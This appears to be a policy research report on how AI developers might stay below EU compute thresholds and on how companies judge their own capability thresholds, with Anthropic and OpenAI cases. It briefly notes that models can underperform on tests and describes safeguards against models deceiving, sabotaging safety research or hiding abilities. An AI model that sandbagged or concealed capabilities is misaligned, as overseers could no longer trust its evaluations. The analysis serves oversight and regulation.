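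Firms also benefited from knowing the measurement conditions in advance. Carmakers knew the laboratory routine and banks knew the date, so both could do well when measured and behave differently afterwards. Developers who test their own AI models also know the test conditions in advance, and often choose some of them.

A precise definition did not prevent avoidance, but it affected how regulators could respond. Chip specifications are exact and public, and customers would soon notice if a chip performed differently from its description, so Nvidia redesigned its products openly. The Commerce Department could see the changes and rewrite the rule within a year. With Telegram, the definition is unclear and the company holds the data, and after two years the Commission had not publicly settled whether the company's number was wrong.

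## How could AI developers stay below a compute trigger, and have any done so?

A developer can stay below a compute trigger by training a smaller model, or by arranging its work so that less of the computation counts. The EU's counting rules allow some of the second approach, mainly when a small model learns from a larger one. Public compute figures can't show whether any developer has done either on purpose, because most are outsiders' estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of two or more.

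### Measuring a training run

In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. Or it can work from the design of the model. For many large language models, the total C is roughly:

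C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold.

The first method's result depends heavily on the share of their top speed that the chips average. Suppose a developer uses Nvidia H100 chips for 6.5 million chip-hours. At the top speed that the Commission uses for this chip, the estimate is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips average 40% of that speed, and 1.16 × 10^25 if they average 50%. The developer can measure the true share, but an outsider usually has to guess.

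The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was almost 1.29 × 10^25. The margin doesn't allow a developer that expects 1.2 × 10^25 to report less, but if one did and the Commission later found the true figure, it would struggle to prove that the developer had lied. Under-reporting is still riskier than it was on the French tax form, since fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

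Developers could easily keep their compute use actually below the trigger. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start training and to track it afterwards. A developer that wanted to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 could train on slightly less data. If many did so, the true totals would show a sharp spike just below the trigger.

### What belongs in the total

Developing a model involves much more than one training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several kinds of work that a narrow count could leave out. Chips perform some mathematically unnecessary operations, such as multiplying by zero. Developers also do work outside the final run, such as preparing data or training a larger model for the final one to learn from. They often train several versions and keep only the best.

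Their main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of R1, another of its models, whose outputs it used to improve V3. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much higher. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, as the research institute Epoch AI notes in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The two models share an initial training run, so the omitted cost is mainly R1's extra training and any experiments, and may be smaller than Casper and colleagues imply.

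They propose seven principles for a standard count:

1. Count all the computation and technical costs that go into a project.
2. Leave out the cost of open resources that others have made freely available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
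7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The sixth principle addresses the trade-off between data generated by a model, which takes a lot of computation but little money, and data written by people, which is expensive but takes almost no computation. A developer facing only a compute threshold could switch to human-written data to stay below it. If there were also a cost threshold, the switch might put the developer over that one.

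The Commission's general rule is also broad. Developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its exceptions, however, differ from the seven principles in several places:

| Computation | Casper and colleagues | Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's own later training | Count | Count |
| Generating private training data with a model, including discarded samples | Count | Count |
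| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Leave out if others released it | Need not count |
| Training a larger model for the final one to learn from | Count, unless others released it openly | Need not count |
| Failed experiments | Count | Need not count if only people learned from them |
| Training a separate model to score outputs | Count | Need not count |
| Safety testing | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Need not count |
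| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Count |

Some of the Commission's exceptions fit the purpose of the threshold. A failed experiment may teach engineers something, but it doesn't directly make the released model more capable. A developer that trains ten full versions and releases the best is a harder case, because choosing among them improves the product. Casper and colleagues would count all ten, and they regard excluding abandoned versions as a loophole. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended excluding them.

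As the last row of the table implies, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could push a developer just below the threshold over it. Exempting that training would prevent this, but a developer could then label ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require a justification that an auditor can check.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has said that its list of exceptions may change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports further guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026, so some details may already be out of date.

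### Learning from data and from larger models

Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated, can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a training run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its data includes 2 trillion tokens written by a model with 400 billion parameters. Generating those tokens took about another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. The total is then about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies.

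If the same data is publicly accessible, the developer does not have to count the computation that produced it. The Commission allows this because developers may be unable to tell such data from other material on the internet. But the exception applies no matter who published the data, even if it was the developer itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count open resources if the same developer released them recently, for example within the six months before it began work on the model.

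The exception for distillation matters more. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer counts the computation used to train the student and to generate any private data for it, but not the computation used to train the teacher. A student with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore stay below the threshold even if training its teacher took 5 × 10^25.

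Pistillo and Villalobos identified this gap in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), before the guidelines appeared. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation. They recommend that regulators allow for up to a roughly tenfold saving when assessing a distilled model. On that basis, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as if it had used 10^25.

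A factor of ten looks too high as a general rule. A 60% saving is a factor of 2.5, and several of the larger figures that Pistillo and Villalobos give describe how much smaller a student model is than its teacher, which is a poor measure of the saving unless the student is equally capable. A fixed factor of ten would also cover many weak models.

It is also unclear whether the EU's exception frees a student model from the duties. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation as one reason for defining a model broadly. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines to mean that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models, even if making them took little computation. By the same reasoning, a student might inherit its teacher's systemic risk status, though that is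 hard to reconcile with a rule that leaves out the teacher's computation.

The developer may also have duties for the teacher model. If it sells access to the teacher, the Act applies. If it keeps the teacher private, the Commission might still treat the model as being on the market, because the guidelines cover models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Distillation would then reduce the number of models the developer has to assess but would not exempt the company.

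### Training in stages

A developer could easily avoid a threshold that counts each run separately by training a model to just below the limit, then training the result again. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the revoked US executive order did not make clear whether later fine-tuning counted. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would apparently have counted it only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations, so two successive runs of 6 × 10^25 operations might have escaped the bill. SB 53 does count later fine-tuning.

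The EU also adds together the compute used in the different stages. A developer that has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP can use only another 10^24 on updates before it must notify the Commission. Training that a contractor does on the developer's behalf counts too. The French rule similarly adds together the workers of closely connected companies.

A developer could argue that any training done after a model's release falls outside the compute total. The Act's preamble refers to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", although the Commission expects developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life.

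Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They get this figure from research on how a model's error rate falls as training grows. Results vary by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% improvement, which requires:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer must add about 14.4% more compute before the gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. Most fine-tuning adds less than 1%. At the end of 2024, one website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, so regulators could not realistically track every change.

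For the original developer, the proposal would be looser than the EU's rule. A run of 9 × 10^24 followed by 14% more training would reach 1.03 × 10^25 without counting as above the threshold. The 15% limit would also be a new threshold to stay below, although Pistillo and Villalobos would add up repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning below the limit could still have a large effect. They cite a case in which training with 0.1–1% of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks.

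The EU handles the many small modifications to AI models by setting separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it only has to document the modification.

Another method, model expansion, starts with a trained model, makes it larger and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it saves 20–76% of the computation. The EU's guidelines largely prevent developers from counting only the later training, because a developer that starts from existing parameters must include the computation that produced them. Model expansion still uses less computation even when all of it is counted, so a model made this way could be more capable than its total suggests.

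### Computation when the model is in use

A developer can also train a model with less compute and use more to produce each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of computation per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and programming, even larger increases can replace more. This extra computation doesn't count towards the EU threshold unless the developer uses the answers as private training data.

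This is an expensive way to avoid a threshold for a service with millions of users, because the developer pays the extra cost on every answer rather than once, during training. But a person seeking help with one dangerous task might need only a few of these answers, so the risk could remain even if the approach is too expensive for commercial use.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking this computation into account, but a developer couldn't calculate the total before release because it can't know how long future users will let the model run.

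Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened for reasons like these. They still consider compute the best measure available before release. They would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, but they don't expect it to track a fixed level of capability.

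### What the public figures show

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It runs to about the middle of 2025. The estimates are distributed as follows:

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.6–1.8 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2.1–3.8 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5.0–6.4 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| At least 10^25, but no figure | 8 |

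At first sight, this looks like the opposite of avoidance. A notch should leave a gap just above the threshold, but six models exceed it by 20% or less. They include Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 and Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25, both among Epoch's more precise estimates. Their developers could probably have used slightly less compute if they had wanted to stay below the threshold.

However, the figures are only weak evidence that developers ignore the threshold. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after the period the list covers, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Developers knew about the threshold from the end of 2023, but some may not have planned to sell in Europe or may have expected the rules to change.

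Two of the six are also doubtful. Inflection, a US developer, announced a total of 10^25 for its Inflection-2 model, which may be a rounded number. The company said only that the next version, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 implies 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it assumes the model took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

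Epoch's list can't be used to test for an excess of models just below the threshold, because it doesn't count the models in that range. Epoch names 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25, though it can't rule out that they are above it. It also mentions a few others with known totals, such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24.

There is even less evidence at 10^26. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is clearly above that threshold. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Among models with a compute figure, the closest below the threshold is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25. All of these models came out before California's law took effect in January 2026. In 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

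#### Why the estimates would hide bunching

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose totals it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the true figure, and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

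Even better-documented compute totals can be too rough to reveal bunching. In Epoch AI's wider database, *AI Models*, the label "confident" means accurate to within a factor of three. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be listed anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. If nine in ten confident records fall within that range, the typical error is about 0.67 on the logarithmic scale that Garicano and colleagues used for French firms. An error of 0.5 was enough to make the French spike almost invisible.

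Estimating compute from test scores assumes that a model with high scores took a lot of computation to train. If a developer used distillation to make a capable model with a low compute total, the estimate would be too high. The method would therefore tend to hide the restructuring that a regulator would most want to find.

Better disclosure would solve much of this, but many developers reveal little. Epoch counted 70 notable new base models in 2023 and had reported or estimated compute figures for only 44 of them. The eight models in the list above that lack a figure all come from OpenAI or Google. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

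The EU's AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to detect bunching. Developers send it a compute total when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but those notices cover only models above the threshold. The office can also request technical documentation, including the computing resources used, for smaller general-purpose models, except some open-source ones. The Commission generally treats models as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, so these documents could cover the whole range in which bunching might appear.

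The figures would need adjusting first, because the guidelines define training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, as the computation that directly changes the model's parameters. A developer could record 9 × 10^24 under that definition and have a higher total under the one that applies at the threshold.

### Other reasons to train a smaller model

Even accurate totals would not show why a developer stopped where it did, because better training methods could also lower them. But developers saving money this way would have no reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 in particular, so a sharp spike there would still suggest that developers were responding to the rule.

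The cost of serving users is another reason to make models small, though it affects training compute less directly. A model with 50 billion parameters costs roughly half as much to run as one with 100 billion, but training it on twice as much data takes the same total compute. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP because they were small. Keeping them below the threshold would not have freed OpenAI from the EU's duties, because it was also selling larger models that Epoch places above it, so lower running costs are a more likely motive.

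Some developers may not have enough chips. If the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 averaged 40% of the H100's top speed, they would take almost five months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer with a cluster of that size might stay below the European threshold without considering it.

Developers may also have moved towards longer reasoning to get better results, not to avoid regulation. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all use extra computation when they answer, but Epoch believes that all three also exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in training, so their developers gained no exemption from the change. A smaller developer that adopted the technique for better results could still benefit by staying below the threshold.

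The companies with the most capable models have the least to gain from staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the threshold, like a French firm with 2,500 employees facing a rule that starts at 50. Training compute for leading language models has also grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer whose runs were 20% below a threshold would reach it in about seven weeks, so staying below it would soon mean falling far behind.

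Avoidance of the EU threshold is more plausible among smaller developers whose next model would only just exceed it. There may soon be more of these developers, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A developer that expected the threshold to rise would have a reason to keep its next model just below 10^25 for a few months, even if it did not intend to stay there.

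## Who decides that a capability trigger has been crossed, and what does the record show?

The developer usually decides whether a capability trigger has been crossed, and it has much more discretion than it would in counting FLOP. A training run uses a definite amount of computation, even if outsiders can't see the figure, but whether a model can "significantly help" a science student make a biological weapon is a matter of judgement. The company making that judgement has generally also written the threshold and chosen the tests. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have declared several thresholds crossed even though the evidence was incomplete. In other cases, critics say that a company understated its evidence or ignored its own rules. Anthropic has also rewritten some thresholds as its models improved.

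### From wording to sign-off

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on the wording. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires three things:

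- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so overall progress is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would take three years at the original rate.

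Researchers would need to speed up even more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement would take 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. The assumption is rough, but it suggests that a company would reach a threshold set at doubled productivity long before it reached Anthropic's.

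The company also chooses the tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

This flexibility is useful when models reach the top score on existing tests, but the evidence that replaces the tests may be weak. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research. According to a review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that judgement was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that research could accelerate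 greatly before it was fully automated.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation. Anthropic's 2023 policy set specific figures, including 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. The October 2024 revision replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to fix a precise buffer. Researchers have found that models can score below their true ability on tests.

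An outside tester may have to rely on the developer to know whether a result is misleading. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company a checklist of questions about this. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the capabilities it had measured, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

The company also partly controls the timing. Anthropic originally planned a full assessment every three months, then extended the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute. It said the shorter cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That period starts when the company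 reaches its conclusion, which may be well after the model acquired the ability.

A numerical threshold leaves room for judgement too. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining whether progress had doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Method | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
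|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A company could defend an answer above or below 2. The French court case over whether a firm had 49.67 or 50.00 workers raised a similar problem, but there the two auditors were counting the same people.

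With evidence this uncertain, the outcome may depend on which conclusion the company has to prove. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in spring 2025, a model could keep the ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so any serious doubt meant stronger safeguards. Under the current policy, the automated research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. Doubt about the rate of progress therefore tends to leave a model classified as below the threshold, although automation has to be only a plausible cause of the doubling.

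Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Those bodies have to approve a risk report only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so executives would find it hard to hide a plainly false conclusion from staff, though they could more easily defend a generous reading of mixed results.

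### Decisions towards caution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. It was concerned that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model required these protections. It was cautious largely because it could no longer show that Opus 4 passed the "sufficiently far away" test.

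According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also begun work on the safeguards for later models while its most recent one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. When it had to decide about Opus 4, it had already done much of the one-time work that crossing required. In the model of French firms, a cost that an owner has already paid gives no reason to stop at 49 employees. Crossing would still bring Anthropic continuing burdens, such as screening users' requests and sometimes refusing legitimate ones.

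OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the product High for biological and chemical capability and turned on the safeguards for that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example of the precaution that emerging technologies need.

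Both companies released their products when they announced the stricter treatment. These cases are good evidence that a company will accept extra safeguards when it is unsure, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion to the previous night, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by then considered the threshold met. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, provided it has suitable tools and access.

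Before the release, OpenAI said that it had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and planned to offer the model's most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first. The rating therefore had a commercial cost, since most customers could not use some of the model's most valuable abilities. It may also have had a commercial benefit, because security firms can infer from a Critical rating that the model is very good at their work.

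### When did AI-driven progress double?

Anthropic's statements about its automated research threshold changed quickly in the second half of 2026:

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | New wording for the threshold |
| August | Public risk report on models as of 15 July | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
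| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that the July models had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met it |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it, based mainly on expected models |

The fuller, private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly progress, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

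Anthropic reached its conclusion partly because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, Brinsa reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 came from factors other than AI, although it believed AI had been a key factor in keeping the pace up.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed in July. METR's stronger criticism was that the public report put the estimate below 2 without disclosing how close it was to 2 or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher.

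By November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought its results showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, so the requirement that automation be a plausible cause seemed easy to meet.

Anthropic went less far in its statement on 10 November. It said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. It had a sensible reason to count expectations, since much of the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind the new models is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to recognise an acceleration until after it had happened.

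The safety report of 9 November and the prospectus are compatible because the report assesses a single model and the prospectus assesses the company's whole research programme. But Zinner points out that the prospectus does not identify the future models or give a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects. Outsiders can see that the company made a cautious declaration, but they cannot judge whether it was early or late.

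The setting may have encouraged candour. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, and METR had published its estimate of roughly doubled progress five days earlier. Crossing also did not require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. It does bring other duties:

- Anthropic plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development.
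- An outside reviewer must examine any risk report on such a capable model if the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.
- Anthropic must delay development if necessary to make a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same level, or strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument themselves.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

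In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

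OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model.

The complaint is an allegation, and the ambiguity makes a breach harder to establish. But the ambiguity also means that a developer can accept that a model is above a threshold and still choose how to read the safeguard requirement. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a second capability, autonomy, which OpenAI also assesses. OpenAI published this clarification with the model, so outsiders had no chance to dispute it before the release.

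### Changes to the thresholds

Anthropic can rewrite its own thresholds and has done so repeatedly. It publishes a log of its changes, which makes its record easier to examine than most.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt without human help now led to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability, at the level first set, did not justify ASL-3 |
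| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two levels and added one for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders | The relevant threats did not mainly depend on insiders stealing a model |
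| February 2026 | Merged the two AI research levels into one and ended the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Acting alone could leave less careful companies in the lead |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Ruled out crossing the AI research threshold while overall progress is steady or slowing | A steady trend might not lead to further acceleration |

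Not all of the changes weakened the policy. Anthropic added two important thresholds, and a regulator would want a poor measure replaced with a better one. Some of the timing still invites suspicion. The change to ASL-3 security came about a week before Anthropic first applied that standard, and the July revision took effect a week before the date that the August risk report covers. In both cases the company was close to a decision that the new wording affected, but that is also when staff examine the wording most closely and notice its flaws.

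The February 2026 revision made the largest difference. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares it with the earlier policy. Under that policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, which had previously defined the higher level. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a strong safety argument at that point, but it no longer commits to making one itself regardless of what competitors do.

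The baseline has since also become more demanding. Suppose progress ran at one unit a year until 2024, then at 1.3 units a year for several model generations for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the February wording, Anthropic would reach the threshold at two units a year. Under the July wording, which requires double the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help, it would need 2.6. The change makes sense if the purpose is to isolate the effect of AI, but it also lets a company progress faster before the duties begin.

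Anthropic's main reason for the February revision was that a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its influence over safety. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a high threshold crossed, because doing so could have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is the same incentive that produces bunching in the notch model, except that the firm adjusts its judgement instead of its size. The statement deserves some weight because it is unflattering to Anthropic, though it was also part of the company's case for relieving itself of expensive commitments.

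Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met less than nine months after it had greatly reduced the burden that crossing it would impose. We would expect this sequence from Anthropic's account of the incentive. However, its models also improved a great deal in those months, so it might have declared the threshold met under the old policy too. We can't separate the two explanations with only one company and one threshold.

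Williams and Freund were at first mainly critical of the revision, particularly because it ended the pause commitment. They came to see it more favourably because they think an honest policy is better than promises a company won't keep. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also found no explanation for removing nuclear and radiological risks from the policy.

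### What outsiders can't check

These decisions come from only two companies, which publish more about their reasoning than the law requires, so their behaviour may not be typical of other developers. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. It is more complete when a company declares a threshold crossed, because the company then has to announce new safeguards and explain them to customers. It can usually release a model it places below a threshold with only a short statement and a selection of test results.

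Outside reviewers see more, but the company controls their access. METR examined unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had internal evidence for placing Claude Opus 4 below the next autonomy threshold, and showed it to METR privately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

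METR's later study of Anthropic's research had better terms, because METR could disclose when the company used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

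A test for bunching would need the results for every model a company assessed, including how close each came to the threshold and how much effort the testers made. If many models fell just short and later tests by others placed them above the threshold, that would suggest under-reporting. Models could also fall just short because companies deliberately trained them to be less capable in the relevant area, which would be real restraint. Too few decisions have been published to show either pattern, and they may not include the models that a company had the most doubt about but said the least about.

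## How far does the evidence carry over to AI developers?

Too few company decisions about AI triggers are public to measure bunching directly, so predictions have to start from the evidence on French firms and US banks and allow for the differences. The biggest difference is how much a firm gives up by staying below the threshold. A French owner who stops at 49 employees may have wanted only a few more, whereas a leading AI developer wants many times the compute at which the EU's duties begin, so it is unlikely to train a smaller model to avoid them. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below a compute trigger, and any developer may be tempted to interpret capability test results in its own favor.

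### How AI developers differ

| | French firms at 50 employees | US banks at $10 billion | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of crossing | About 0.2 of a worker's yearly wage in one estimate, more in others | About 0.4% of profit, perhaps over 1% | Roughly €1 million per model for testing and documents, plus any safeguards and delay |
| Gain from growth | Small for a firm that wants 55 workers | Larger, and available in one step by merger | Very large for leaders, small for a developer that wants slightly more than the limit |
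| Speed of growth | 39% of firms with 46–49 workers reached 50 within three years | About 2–4% a year in 2011–12 | Largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year |
| Number near the threshold | Thousands | About ten at a time | Up to 15 companies, in one official US estimate |
| Who measures | Employer | Bank, with examiners checking | Developer, usually |
| Penalty for a false figure | None on the tax form | Fines, and prosecution for deliberate falsification | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU |
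| Who writes the threshold | Parliament | Congress | Lawmakers for compute, the company itself for most capabilities |

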